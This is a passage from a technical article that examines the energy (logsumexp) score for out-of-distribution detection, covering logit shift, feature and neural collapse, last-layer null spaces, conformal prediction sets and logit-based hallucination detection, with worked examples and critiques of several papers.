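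A density, however, is a comparison between inputs, and their argument covers only the training images. The loss contains no term for unfamiliar inputs, and the weights that raise S on training images also process every other input. A newly initialised network with ten classes has logits near zero, so its scores are near log 10, or 2.3. The SVHN house number that Liu and colleagues use as an example scored 7.11 on a network trained on CIFAR-10. Training presumably raised that score too, though by less than it raised the score of the CIFAR-10 photograph, which reached 11.19.

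### What gradient descent fixes

In practice S does not wander freely, because the training algorithm settles much of what the loss leaves open. The gradient of the loss with respect to row j of the last layer W is

(p_j(x) − t_j) h(x)

where t_j is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Both the probabilities and the t_j add up to 1, so the gradients of the K rows add up to zero, for every input and at every step. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sum of the rows exactly where it started. The same is true of the constants that most networks add to the logits, and momentum, which averages successive gradients, doesn't alter it.

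The mean logit of an input is the average row of W multiplied by h(x), plus the average constant. With random starting weights, the average row is about 30 times shorter than a single row for a thousand classes. Weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, shortens it further, and no gradient counteracts this. At a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, about 22,000 steps of plain gradient descent remove two thirds of its remaining length. The mean logit therefore stays close to zero for both familiar and unfamiliar inputs, though it varies slightly because the features h(x) change during training.

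This largely removes the arbitrary c(x), and it also reveals what S measures. Each log probability equals the corresponding logit minus S. Averaging over the classes and rearranging gives

S(x) = mean logit − (log p_1(x) + … + log p_K(x)) / K

If the mean logit is zero, S depends only on the softmax probabilities. Its minimum is log K, when all classes are equally likely, and it rises as the network gives some classes probabilities closer to zero. The information S adds to softmax confidence then comes from the small probabilities of the unlikely classes, which the largest probability hardly reflects.

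The ambiguous photograph from the previous section, with logits (9, 8.8, 0), still scores higher than the unfamiliar object, with logits (5, 2, 0), after each set of logits is shifted to a mean of zero. The scores are then 3.7 and 2.7, because the network rules out the third class much more strongly for the photograph. So S can outperform softmax confidence without being a density, and it is closer to a measure of how strongly the network separates the classes.

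Adaptive optimisers such as Adam break the exact cancellation because they rescale each weight's gradient separately. Gradients of −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 add up to zero, but Adam's first step moves all three weights by roughly the same distance, one up and two down, so their sum falls. The mean logit can therefore drift in networks trained this way, and the drift can vary between inputs. Computing the mean logit for some familiar and unfamiliar inputs shows whether this has happened.

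### Penalising logit shift in graph networks

In *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024) tried to control the level of the logits directly. They worked on graphs, such as citation networks in which each node is a paper and the classifier predicts its subject. An earlier graph detector, GNNSafe, repeatedly averages each node's score with those of its neighbours. This helps when neighbours are of the same kind, but one node with an extreme score can distort its neighbours' scores.

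NODESAFE adds two penalties to the training loss. They discourage differences between nodes in the sum of the logits, which is the logit shift c(x), and in the length (norm) of the logit vector. The table shows AUROCs in per cent for models trained without OOD data. Cora is a citation network, and its AUROCs are averaged over three kinds of artificial OOD data. The arXiv test uses papers from later years, and the Twitch test uses social networks from other regions.

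| Graph | GNNSafe | Both penalties | Norm penalty only | Shift penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 91.3 | 94.4 | 92.6 | 69.3 |
| arXiv | 71.1 | 72.4 | 71.9 | 61.5 |
| Twitch | 66.8 | 90.0 | 86.2 | 65.4 |

With both penalties, FPR95 on Twitch fell from 76% to 47%. On arXiv it fell only from 87% to 84%, and classification accuracy dropped by two points. Most of the benefit came from the norm penalty. Adding the shift penalty helped a little, but using it alone made detection worse than using no penalty, and much worse on Cora.

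Yang and colleagues suspect that the shift is hard to control as long as the scores are unbounded. Another possible cause is the penalty's formula, which divides the variation in the logit sums by their average. Ordinary training tends to keep that average near zero, which can make the penalty very large, and if the average is negative, the penalty rewards variation. If this caused the poor result, the result is weak evidence about whether logit shift matters.

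The paper's theoretical support for the norm penalty also contains a mistake. According to Proposition 3.3, S is at most log C + M/√C for C classes and logits of norm M. With seven classes, as in Cora, and logits that are all zero except for one equal to 10, M is 10 and the stated limit is 1.95 + 3.78 = 5.73, but S is log(exp 10 + 6), or 10.0. The proof maximizes S only over vectors whose logits are all equal, which excludes the vectors dominated by a single class that a confident classifier produces.

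No logit can exceed the norm M, so a correct upper limit on S is M + log C, or 11.95 here. The proposition's lower limit, log C − M/√C, is right. Equal norms therefore keep S within bounds, as the method requires, but the range is nearly twice as wide as the paper states.

Within that range, S depends on how the norm is distributed over the classes. With a norm of 10, S is 10.0 when one logit dominates and 7.8 when two equal logits dominate. Equalising the norms therefore makes S behave more like softmax confidence, which is one reason to doubt that the improvement on graphs comes from a better estimate of density.

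### Scores that rise far from the data

A density has to fall towards zero far from the data, or its total over all inputs would be infinite. The score S of a standard classifier tends to grow there instead. Far enough out, each logit of a ReLU network changes at a steady rate, so S changes at the rate of the fastest-rising logit, or of the slowest-falling one if they all fall. Hein and colleagues' theorem that the classifier's confidence approaches 100% far from the data relies on the same steady change in the logits.

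If the mean logit is zero, the rates must also average zero, so they cannot all be negative, as they would need to be for S to keep falling and the detector to correctly flag the input. Unless the rates are all equal, at least one is positive and S rises without limit. The mechanism that removes the arbitrary c(x) therefore also makes distant inputs score as more familiar than the training data. Suppose the logits of cat, dog and truck change by 0.3, 0.1 and −0.4 per unit of distance. Leaving out constants, S is 3.1 at a distance of 10 and 30 at a distance of 100.

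It also means that no density exists for such a classifier if inputs can be arbitrarily large. With a mean logit of zero, S is at least log K, so exp S is at least K and its integral over an unbounded space is infinite. Z is finite for images because pixel values have a fixed range, but sensor readings and table columns often have no such range. If someone records a weight in grams instead of kilograms, the value becomes a thousand times larger, and the score may well go up. Checking the range of each input catches errors like this more reliably than S does.

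S grows far from the training data because of the ReLU architecture. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, which build each logit from bumps centred on the training points. Far from all the bumps, every logit approaches zero, so the probabilities become equal and S approaches log K instead of rising.

### Ambiguous inputs and unfamiliar inputs

A measure of epistemic uncertainty should respond to missing training data and not to ambiguity in the input, but ambiguity can also lower S. Suppose a clear photograph of a cat has logits (8, −4, −4) for cat, dog and truck, and a clear photograph of a dog has (−4, 8, −4). Both score 8.0. A blurred photograph that could show either animal may have features halfway between the two. Because the last layer is linear, the blurred photograph's logits are then also halfway, at (2, 2, −4), and its score is 2.7.

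| Input | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Softmax confidence | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cat | 8, −4, −4 | practically 100% | 8.0 |
| Blurred cat or dog | 2, 2, −4 | 50% | 2.7 |
| Fox | 2, 2, −4 | 50% | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 5, −2, −3 | 99.9% | 5.0 |

A threshold of 4 would flag the blurred photograph, which is in-distribution, and accept the aeroplane, which is out-of-distribution. The drop in the photograph's score has a general cause. Logsumexp is convex, so an input with features midway between those of two others can never score above the average of their scores. Ambiguity can lower S enough for an in-distribution input to be flagged, though it doesn't always, as the photograph with logits (9, 8.8, 0) showed.

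The fox in the table and the blurred photograph have the same logits, so both score 2.7, and no other function of the logits could separate them. But the uncertainty about the fox is epistemic, since labelled photographs of foxes would resolve it, while the uncertainty about the blurred photograph is aleatoric, since no amount of data would reveal which animal it shows. Mukhoti and colleagues built Dirty-MNIST, a set of deliberately ambiguous digits, to test detectors on this distinction. The score can also miss epistemic uncertainty, because an unfamiliar input whose features coincide with those of a clear cat scores 8.0.

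S can also change while the amount of training data stays the same. Doubling the logits 3, 2 and −1 to 6, 4 and −2 lowers the loss on a cat photograph from 0.33 to 0.13 and raises S from 3.3 to 6.1. Further training on images the network already classifies correctly therefore tends to enlarge the logits, and S with them. This is harmless for a detector whose threshold is set after training, but it means that a score of 6 in one network doesn't indicate less epistemic uncertainty than a score of 3 in another.

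### Using the score to size prediction sets

Despite these problems, researchers still use S as an epistemic signal, as Akhavan Attar, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2026) do in *Softmax Is Not Enough (for Adaptive Conformal Classification)*. Conformal classifiers return a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. They give each label a nonconformity score, which is higher for less plausible labels, and keep every label that scores below a threshold set on held-out data. Ideally, the set is small for easy inputs and large for difficult ones.

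Akhavan Attar and colleagues multiply the nonconformity scores by a smoothed, always positive version of S. Inputs with a higher S get larger nonconformity scores, so fewer labels pass the threshold and the prediction set is smaller. The table gives the average number of labels in the set for a ResNet-56 trained on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, with a 95% coverage target. APS, RAPS and SAPS are three standard nonconformity scores, and the unfamiliar images are scenes from Places365.

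| Base score | Familiar images, without S → with S | Unfamiliar images, without S → with S |
|---|---|---|
| APS | 6.91 → 6.49 | 14.91 → 93.40 |
| RAPS | 8.17 → 6.18 | 8.95 → 9.05 |
| SAPS | 7.47 → 5.94 | 8.82 → 9.53 |

Sets for familiar images became smaller while still containing the correct label 95% of the time. With a 90% target, there was almost no difference on CIFAR-100. For unfamiliar images, APS sets grew to nearly all 100 labels. APS adds up the probabilities of all labels at least as likely as the one in question. Its score therefore can't exceed 1, and multiplying it by a small factor can bring every label under the threshold at once. RAPS and SAPS add a penalty for each further label, which probably explains why their sets hardly grew.

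To prove that energy is a valid measure of epistemic uncertainty, the paper shows that energy is the negative log of the model's implied density, up to a constant. That is true by definition, because the implied density is exp(S)/Z. It would bear on epistemic uncertainty only if the implied density matched the real density of the data, and cross-entropy training doesn't ensure that.

Akhavan Attar and colleagues also report that "hard, ambiguous, low-density or OOD samples" all get lower scores. In their example, two CIFAR-100 images had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.998, but S was 32.5 for the image the network classified correctly and 14.1 for the one it misclassified, whose true label ranked 27th. This is good evidence that S reflects difficulty in general, which is what a prediction set needs. The coverage guarantee holds for any such rescaling, so the method works whether or not S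 is epistemic.

Their most relevant result for the epistemic reading comes from an unbalanced version of CIFAR-100, in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. Average scores on test images were similar across groups of classes after balanced training, but lower for the rare classes after unbalanced training. The test images were no more ambiguous in the second case, so S did respond to a lack of data. But unbalanced training also biases a network towards common classes, which by itself lowers its confidence on rare ones. Reducing the number of training images equally for all classes would separate the two effects.

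### Logits in language models

A language model is also a classifier. At each position it computes one logit for every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary, and softmax turns these logits into probabilities for the next token. Researchers have therefore tried to use the level of the logits to detect hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers.

The usual comparison is semantic entropy, which samples several answers to a question, groups those with the same meaning, and measures how evenly the answers are spread across the groups. Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semantic Energy* that if a model gives the same wrong answer five times, all the answers fall into one group and the entropy is zero, as if the model were certain. In some datasets, close to half of the unanimous answers were wrong.

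Their alternative keeps the groups but replaces the probabilities with logits. It averages the negative logits of the tokens in the answers, and a lower value counts as more reliable. Although they call this an energy and cite Liu and colleagues, it isn't the logsumexp score, because it uses only the logit of each token the model chose. The AUROCs below (in per cent) measure how well each method separates correct from incorrect answers, first on all questions and then on those where every sampled answer agreed. CSQA here is a set of questions in Chinese, and TriviaQA is in English.

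| Model and questions | Semantic entropy, all | Semantic energy, all | Semantic energy, unanimous answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 71.6 | 76.1 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 69.6 | 74.8 | 62.1 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, CSQA | 77.4 | 80.2 | 58.9 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 75.1 | 81.0 | 65.8 |

Semantic entropy is always zero when the answers are unanimous, so its AUROC on them is 50% by construction and any informative signal would beat it. Ma and colleagues attribute the improvement to epistemic uncertainty that softmax discards, but their experiments can't establish this because semantic entropy was the only baseline. A chosen token's logit is its log probability plus S at that position, so averaging logits combines the answer's average log probability, which softmax keeps, with the average of S. The average log probability might have done just as well without S.

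The overall level of the logits is also less constrained in language models than in image classifiers trained by plain gradient descent. Adding 5 to every logit at one position lowers the energy there by 5 without changing the generated text. Developers usually train language models with adaptive optimisers, which do not conserve the mean logit. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem in their derivation by assuming that an ideal normaliser, a sum over every possible next token in the real world, is the same at every position. This assumption can't be tested directly because nobody can compute the sum.

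Later work on hallucinations casts doubt on the epistemic reading. *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) classifies logit-based detectors as mainly reflecting aleatoric or combined uncertainty. It instead looks for epistemic uncertainty in the disagreement between a model's expert blocks, the parallel subnetworks that share the computation in some language models. Like S, this signal requires only one pass through the model.

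## How the score fails when features collapse

The last layer computes the logits from the features alone, so if the network maps an OOD input to the same features as an ID input, both get the same energy score and no threshold can separate them. Van Amersfoort et al. (2020) named this fault feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*.

S can also miss an unfamiliar input whose features differ greatly from familiar ones, because the last layer discards most of the information in the features. This fault and feature collapse look the same in the logits, but they need different remedies.

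### Losing the difference in the features or in the last layer

Suppose a classifier has three features and two classes, and the rows of its last layer W are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). The logits equal the first two features, and the third has no effect on them. A familiar input with features (6, 1, 0) has logits 6 and 1, so its score is S = log(exp 6 + exp 1) ≈ 6.007. The table shows two ways an unfamiliar input can get exactly the same score.

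| Fault | Features of the familiar input | Features of the unfamiliar input | S for both | Can another score based on the features separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-layer blindness | (6, 1, 0) | (6, 1, 50) | 6.007 | Yes, from the third feature |
| Feature collapse | (6, 1, 0) | (6, 1, 0) | 6.007 | No |

With last-layer blindness, the operator can keep the network and compute the score directly from the features instead of the logits. After feature collapse, no score computed from these features will help. An earlier layer or another network's features may still separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs. Otherwise, someone has to retrain the body.

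Real cases are usually less clear. An unfamiliar input might have the features (6, 1, 0.3), and whether 0.3 is unusual depends on how much the third feature varies among familiar inputs.

van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, illustrate collapse with points on a plane. They trained a network to tell two clusters apart and then gave it a grid of points covering the area around them. The network squeezed the plane onto a single line, and one marked point, which had been well away from both clusters, landed on top of a class.

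### Why training discards the difference

Information that doesn't help to predict the label can't lower the cross-entropy loss, however useful it would be for recognising unfamiliar inputs.

The 2020 paper gives a small example. Each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The label is the sign of x₁, occasionally flipped at random. The best possible classifier ignores x₂, so it gives the same output for (1, 1000) as for (1, 0), although an x₂ of 1000 is about a thousand standard deviations from any in the training data.

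Whether the classifier should ignore an abnormal value of x₂ depends on what x₂ measures. If the inputs are medical measurements, a doctor would want to know about the abnormal value. If x₂ is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier should ignore it. The labels are the same in both cases, so the classifier can't learn from them which case applies.

In this example the loss penalizes any dependence of the logits on x₂, because that dependence would only add noise to the prediction. The features can still contain x₂ without affecting the loss, as long as W discards it. Cross-entropy alone therefore permits feature collapse but doesn't require it.

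Weight decay can push a model to discard input directions that don't help it predict the label. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026) show this for a linear model in *Beyond the Class Subspace*. Each input is the sum of a fixed class direction, multiplied by +1 or −1 according to its label, and noise that is independent of the label. Weights on other directions add to the weight penalty without improving the prediction, so they are zero in the best model. Shifting an input at right angles to the class direction then leaves its features unchanged.

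Their argument also requires, though they do not state it, that the noise in the other directions be unrelated to the noise along the class direction. If two pixels share the same camera noise and only one contains information about the label, subtracting the other from it improves the prediction, so training favors keeping both.

### When every training image comes from one domain

The problem should be worst when all the classes share a domain, such as chest X-rays. Knowing that an image is an X-ray would help to reject a photograph of a street, but it doesn't help to tell one disease from another. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) analyze this case in *Domain Feature Collapse*. They prove that, under their assumptions, if training finds a representation that keeps everything needed to predict the label and as little else about the input as possible, that representation has zero mutual information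 with the domain features, which means it contains no information about them.

Ordinary training doesn't explicitly minimise information about the input, and the paper acknowledges that such complete compression may not occur in practice. The theorem explains why training doesn't reward domain information, but it doesn't establish where the features of an out-of-distribution input will land, because mutual information is an average over the training distribution. A representation could satisfy the theorem by ignoring every domain feature that varies among X-rays, yet still map a street scene to a distant value and so allow perfect detection of the scene.

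### Training objectives that reward collapse

Some training objectives favour collapse more directly than cross-entropy does. Van Amersfoort and colleagues (2021) studied deep kernel learning, which puts a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training points, on top of a network's features. The training objective for deep kernel learning includes a penalty equal to the logarithm of a determinant computed from the similarities between the training inputs' features.

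For two inputs with similarity k and a noise level of 0.01, the determinant is 1.01² − k². The penalty is the natural log of this determinant, which is 0.02 when the features are far apart (k = 0) and −3.9 when they are identical (k = 1), so the network can improve the objective by moving features together. The determinant covers only training inputs, so the features of OOD inputs join theirs only if the network maps unfamiliar inputs the way it has learned to map familiar ones.

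With CIFAR-10 as the ID set and SVHN as the OOD set, one deep kernel model classified 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its AUROC for OOD detection was 49.8%, no better than guessing. The same type of model reached an AUROC of 95.9% with a network constrained to keep different inputs apart. That network was also a Wide-ResNet instead of a VGG-19, so the constraint may not account for the whole improvement. A second type of deep kernel model reached an AUROC of 87.6% with an unconstrained VGG-19, so detection is possible with that architecture.

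The 2020 paper offers a cleaner comparison, using a classifier that measures the distance from an input's features to a centre for each class. Adding a penalty that keeps the output sensitive to changes in the input raised AUROC on SVHN from 86.1% to 92.7%, while accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect that the large variety within each CIFAR-10 class leads the network to map very different images close to the same centre. An ordinary softmax network had an AUROC of 90.6%, so feature collapse harmed it less than it harmed the distance-based classifier without the penalty.

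### Directions the last layer ignores

Isaac-Medina, Che and colleagues (2025), in *FEVER-OOD*, worked out when last-layer blindness occurs. Let x be a familiar input, v an unfamiliar one, and δ = h(v) − h(x) the difference between their features. Because the last layer is linear, the logits of v are

f(v) = W h(v) = W h(x) + Wδ = f(x) + Wδ

If the feature vectors of two inputs differ by δ, and the final layer's weight matrix W gives Wδ = 0, the inputs have identical logits and therefore identical energy scores. The bias added to each logit doesn't change this, since it is the same for both inputs. The vectors δ for which Wδ = 0 form the null space of W, whose dimension is the number of features minus the rank of W. The rank can't exceed the number of classes, because W has one row per class.

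| Features | Classes | Blind directions, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 10 | 118 |
| 128 | 100 | 28 |
| 512 | 10 | 502 |
| 2,048 | 1,000 | 1,048 |

Isaac-Medina and colleagues used 128 features for both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. (The 2024 version of *FEVER-OOD* gives 18 blind directions for CIFAR-100, but 128 − 100 is 28.) ResNet-18 has 512 features and ResNet-50 has 2,048. The result applies to every score computed from the logits, including softmax confidence and the largest logit, so switching from the energy score to one of those doesn't help.

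These counts make the problem look worse than it usually is. A difference between feature vectors has no effect on the logits, and therefore none on S, only if it lies entirely in the null space of W. A random difference in the 512-dimensional feature space almost never does. On average, 10/512 of its squared length lies in the ten directions that affect the logits, which corresponds to about 14% of its length. A random difference of length 50 therefore has a component of length about 7 in those directions, which may be enough to change the score noticeably. The dimension of the null space is the number of independent directions in which OOD inputs can differ without changing the score, but only measurements on real inputs can show how many OOD inputs go undetected this way.

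Isaac-Medina and colleagues shrink the null space of W by inserting an extra linear layer that shortens the feature vector before it reaches W. But two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so ten logits still depend on at most ten directions in the original features. The extra layer can, however, change what the body learns during training.

### Directions the last layer barely reads

Moving the features in a direction outside the null space of W can also have very little effect on the logits. The singular value decomposition of W gives a set of perpendicular directions in feature space, each with a singular value, which is the factor by which W multiplies the length of a step in that direction. Directions in the null space have singular value zero. Let σ be the smallest nonzero singular value. A step of length d perpendicular to the null space changes the logit vector by at least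 σd, and by exactly σd if the step is in the direction with singular value σ. If σ is 0.02, a step of length 50 can change the logit vector by as little as 1.

S can't change by more than the logits do, because its gradient with respect to the logits is the vector of softmax probabilities, whose Euclidean length is at most 1. Moving along a weak direction can therefore change S only slightly.

A step in the features can change the logits a lot and still barely change S. Isaac-Medina and colleagues wanted the smallest change in S that a step of a given length can produce, but minimised the change in the logits instead because that problem is easier to solve. The two problems can have very different answers. In the example with rows (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), both non-zero singular values are 1, so W has no weak direction outside its null space. Moving the features from (6, 1, 0) to (6, −50,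 0) is a step of length 51, and it lowers the second logit by the same amount, from 1 to −50. But S only falls from 6.007 to 6.000, and raising the first feature by 0.007 at the same time would leave S unchanged.

S reduces all the logits to one number, so inputs with very different logits can share a score. If the logits can move independently, a step of any length can leave S unchanged, whatever the singular values are. If the mean logit has to stay at zero, very long steps always raise S, which makes an unfamiliar input look more familiar. A larger σ moves the logits of different inputs further apart, but not necessarily their scores.

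In an ordinary classifier trained by plain gradient descent, the weakest direction is probably the one that raises all the logits together. Training doesn't change the sum of the rows of W, except that weight decay shrinks it. The smallest of the K singular values is at most √K times the length of the average row, so it shrinks too. A ten-class network with 512 features already has 502 blind directions, and it is then close to having a 503rd.

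### Domain-Sensitivity Collapse

*FEVER-OOD* describes which differences the last layer would miss but doesn't predict which differences OOD inputs will have. In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, Yang and colleagues try to connect the two for classifiers trained on a single domain. They argue that training concentrates the features in the few directions that separate the classes and suppresses the directions that would reveal a change of domain. They call this Domain-Sensitivity Collapse.

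The directions in which ID features vary most make up what they call the class subspace. For C classes it usually has about C − 1 dimensions, because C class averages span at most that many, just as three points always lie in a plane. Any feature vector is the sum of a part inside the class subspace and a remainder at right angles to it. The theory makes three assumptions:

1. The remainder is small for ID inputs, with an average squared length of at most τ².
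2. Inside the class subspace, OOD features lie within a distance ε of ID features.
3. The last layer hardly reads the remainder: W multiplies its length by at most η.

Proposition 1 then limits how far apart the energy scores of ID and OOD data can be:

distance between the two sets of scores ≤ ‖W‖ε + ητ

Here ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average amount the scores in one set must move to reproduce the other. The same bound holds for S.

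The proof follows the same steps as the analysis of singular values. The scores can't differ by more than the logits do, and the logits differ by W times the difference in features. The part of the feature difference inside the class subspace changes the logits by at most ‖W‖ε, and the part outside changes them by at most η(τ + τ′), where τ′ is the size of the remainder for OOD inputs.

The proposition leaves out τ′, so its bound can fail. Suppose the first row of W is (1, 0, 0.1) instead of (1, 0, 0), and the class subspace consists of the first two features. An ID input at (6, 1, 0) and an OOD input at (6, 1, 50) match inside the subspace, so ε is 0. The ID remainder is also 0, so the stated bound requires equal scores. But S is 6.0 for the ID input and 11.0 for the OOD input. With τ′ = 50 and η = 0.1, the corrected bound is 5, which allows for the difference.

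The omission matters because remainders are small for ID inputs but usually larger for OOD inputs. The paper measured a larger average remainder for OOD inputs in 38 of 40 comparisons, covering eight datasets with five splits each.

### What the bound leaves open

Even when corrected, the bound can't predict that S will fail on a given dataset, mainly because of its second assumption, that OOD features match ID features inside the class subspace. If they do, and the last layer depends little on feature components outside that subspace, the scores must be similar. But the theory doesn't explain why a satellite photograph should match tissue samples in the directions that separate one tissue from another.

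Similar scores also don't imply poor detection. If every ID input scored 6.007 and every OOD input scored 6.006, the Wasserstein distance would be 0.001, but AUROC would be 100%. For detection to be poor, the distance would have to be small compared with the spread of the ID scores, which the proposition doesn't account for. A large bound doesn't mean that detection will work either, since the actual distance can be far below it. Yang and colleagues describe the bound as a diagnostic tool and do not claim that it is tight.

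Their experiments are more informative. They trained ResNet-50 networks on eight datasets, each from a single domain such as tissue samples, satellite images, food or rocks, and tested them on images from other domains and on held-out classes from the same domain. They compared S with the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for how much the training features vary in each direction. They also computed the Mahalanobis score from the features of DINOv2, a network that other researchers had trained on varied images without class labels. The table gives average AUROCs as percentages.

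| Score | Other domains | Held-out classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| S, ResNet-50 | 81.7 | 72.9 |
| Mahalanobis, same ResNet-50 | 91.2 | 72.4 |
| Mahalanobis, DINOv2 | 99.6 | 62.3 |

On images from other domains, the Mahalanobis score did much better than S with the same features. The features therefore had not fully collapsed, and much of S's failure comes from the last layer and the score. DINOv2's near-perfect result shows that the images are easy to tell apart, so the ResNet-50 features had probably lost some of the difference, although a better score might recover more of it.

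On held-out classes, using the features directly gave no improvement over S. Feature collapse would produce this result, but it could also arise because held-out classes resemble the training classes far more than images from another domain do. These averages are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

### Neural collapse

Yang and colleagues describe neural collapse as the extreme case of Domain-Sensitivity Collapse. Despite the similar name, neural collapse concerns familiar inputs, while feature collapse is about where unfamiliar ones go. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Detecting Out-of-distribution through the Lens of Neural Collapse*, list its four properties, which appear as training continues after the network has fitted all its training data:

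- The features of each class shrink to a single point, the class average.
- The class points lie at equal distances from their common centre and at equal angles to one another, as widely spread as possible. The cosine of the angle is −1/(C − 1), which gives 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten.
- Each row of W points from the centre towards its own class point.
- The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest point.

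Full neural collapse takes prolonged training, but *MahaVar* (2026) notes that researchers have seen collapse begin much earlier, across many architectures and tasks.

These properties hold for training inputs and tend to hold for new ID inputs, but they don't determine the features of an OOD input. Suppose a network that classifies cats, dogs and trucks has collapsed completely, so that every cat has the logits (8, −4, −4), every dog (−4, 8, −4) and every truck (−4, −4, 8). All ID inputs then score 8.0, and a threshold just below 8 accepts them all. The table shows how an OOD input scores, depending on where its features lie.

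| Where the OOD features land | Logits | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The centre of the class points | 0, 0, 0 | 1.1 | Flagged |
| Halfway from the centre to the cat point | 4, −2, −2 | 4.0 | Flagged |
| The cat point | 8, −4, −4 | 8.0 | Accepted (feature collapse) |
| The cat point plus a step in a blind direction | 8, −4, −4 | 8.0 | Accepted (last-layer blindness) |
| Half as far again beyond the cat point | 12, −6, −6 | 12.0 | Accepted |

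The ID features are equally collapsed in every row, but detection can be perfect or impossible. Tight clusters make detection easier if OOD features fall between them, because S is convex and can't be higher between the class points than at the points themselves. But a network that has learned to map every kind of cat to one point discards many differences between images, and it may discard the same differences in an image of a fox.

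### Evidence that neural collapse helps

Liu and Qin expect OOD features to land near the centre, because training does not optimise the network to align them with the rows of W or push them outwards. They tested this hypothesis on real networks. Throughout the training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ID features aligned more closely with the row of W for their predicted class than SVHN features did. By epoch 50, a detector that uses this alignment already had an AUROC of 94.4% on SVHN, against 91.3% for softmax confidence.

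Their finished detector adds the length of the feature vector to the alignment score. On CIFAR-10, its average AUROC was 90.5%, compared with 90.0% for S. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, alignment alone reached 84.4%, hardly better than S at 84.0%, and adding the length raised it to nearly 89%. Most of the gain on ImageNet therefore came from OOD features being shorter. Such detectors work only if OOD features lie where the hypothesis predicts, and *BootOOD* (2025) criticises many of them for relying on strong assumptions about the angles between ID and OOD features.

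*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (Harun, Gallardo and Kanan, 2025) compares the layers of a VGG17 network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The more tightly a layer's features clustered by class, the better the energy score detected OOD images, with a correlation of 0.77. Depth may explain some of this correlation, because collapse tends to increase with depth and later layers differ from earlier ones in other ways that could help detection.

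They also trained small classifiers on each layer's features to recognise the classes in the OOD datasets. These classifiers did worse where collapse was stronger, with a correlation of −0.60. The more collapsed layers therefore seem to lose information about unfamiliar images while still keeping them apart from familiar ones. Losing the differences among OOD inputs doesn't harm detection as long as their features don't overlap with those of ID inputs.

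Harun and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Haas, Yolland and Rabus, who divided each feature vector by its length. By their account, this caused neural collapse and improved OOD detection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* instead describes the study as showing that features close to neural collapse harm detection and that normalisation partly repairs the damage. The study's title, as listed in *EPA* (2024), links neural collapse with "improved out-of-distribution detection", which fits Harun and colleagues' account. Normalisation also removes differences in feature length, so the improvement need not come from the collapse itself.

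### Evidence that it can hurt

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) made the clusters compact in another way, using a training penalty called CenterLoss. The penalty worsened detection by the paper's own detector, which combines the normalisation that Haas and colleagues studied with Mahalanobis distances at several layers. Tighter clusters are therefore not enough to improve detection, and how training produces them seems to matter.

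*Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues that neural collapse makes detectors miss images with a simple structure, because it squeezes nearly all the variation in the features into the directions that separate the classes and leaves too little elsewhere to reveal such images. Yang and colleagues make a similar argument, and both have the same limit. They explain how the difference between OOD and in-distribution features could disappear, but whether it does for a particular kind of OOD input depends on the network and the data.

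In *Beyond the Class Subspace*, energy performed very differently on two datasets, one of colon tissue samples and the other of greyscale pictures of clothing. The familiar features had collapsed almost completely in both, with less than 3% of their variance within classes, and Yang and colleagues tested both against the same OOD images. At a threshold that caught 95% of the OOD images, energy wrongly flagged 71% of the familiar tissue samples but only 16% of the familiar clothing pictures. The Mahalanobis score wrongly flagged 13% and 6%, so even for the tissue samples, the features still contained most of the difference between familiar and OOD images.

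## Checking a trained classifier for collapse and testing the score

The colon and clothing networks had similarly compact features for ID images, yet energy worked far better on one than on the other, so measurements on ID images alone can't show whether the score will fail. The most useful checks compare the features, logits and energy scores of ID and OOD inputs. They require a few thousand labelled ID images not used in training and some examples of the OOD inputs the operator expects.

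### Effective rank

The covariance matrix of the ID features describes how they vary together, and its eigenvalues are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives that direction's share of the variance, q_i. The effective rank is

r_eff = exp(−(q_1 log q_1 + q_2 log q_2 + …))

If n directions have equal variance and the others have none, the effective rank is n. Suppose the cat, dog and truck network has four features, with eigenvalues 4.5, 4.5, 0.5 and 0.5. Their shares of the total are 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%, the exponent is 1.02, and the effective rank is 2.8. Dividing the effective rank by the number of classes, three, gives a rank ratio of 0.92.

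Full neural collapse leaves C − 1 equal eigenvalues for C classes, so the ratio is (C − 1)/C, or 0.67 for three classes and 0.9 for ten. A ratio near 1 means that the features vary in about as many directions as are needed to separate the classes, and a ratio far above 1 means that they vary in many more.

The calculation takes one pass over the images, plus a few seconds to compute the eigenvalues for 2,048 features. A sample of n images can show variation in at most n − 1 directions, so the sample should contain several times as many images as features.

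### Share of variance within classes

The rank ratio doesn't show whether the main directions separate the classes. The within-class share does:

ρ = average squared distance from the class average / average squared distance from the overall average

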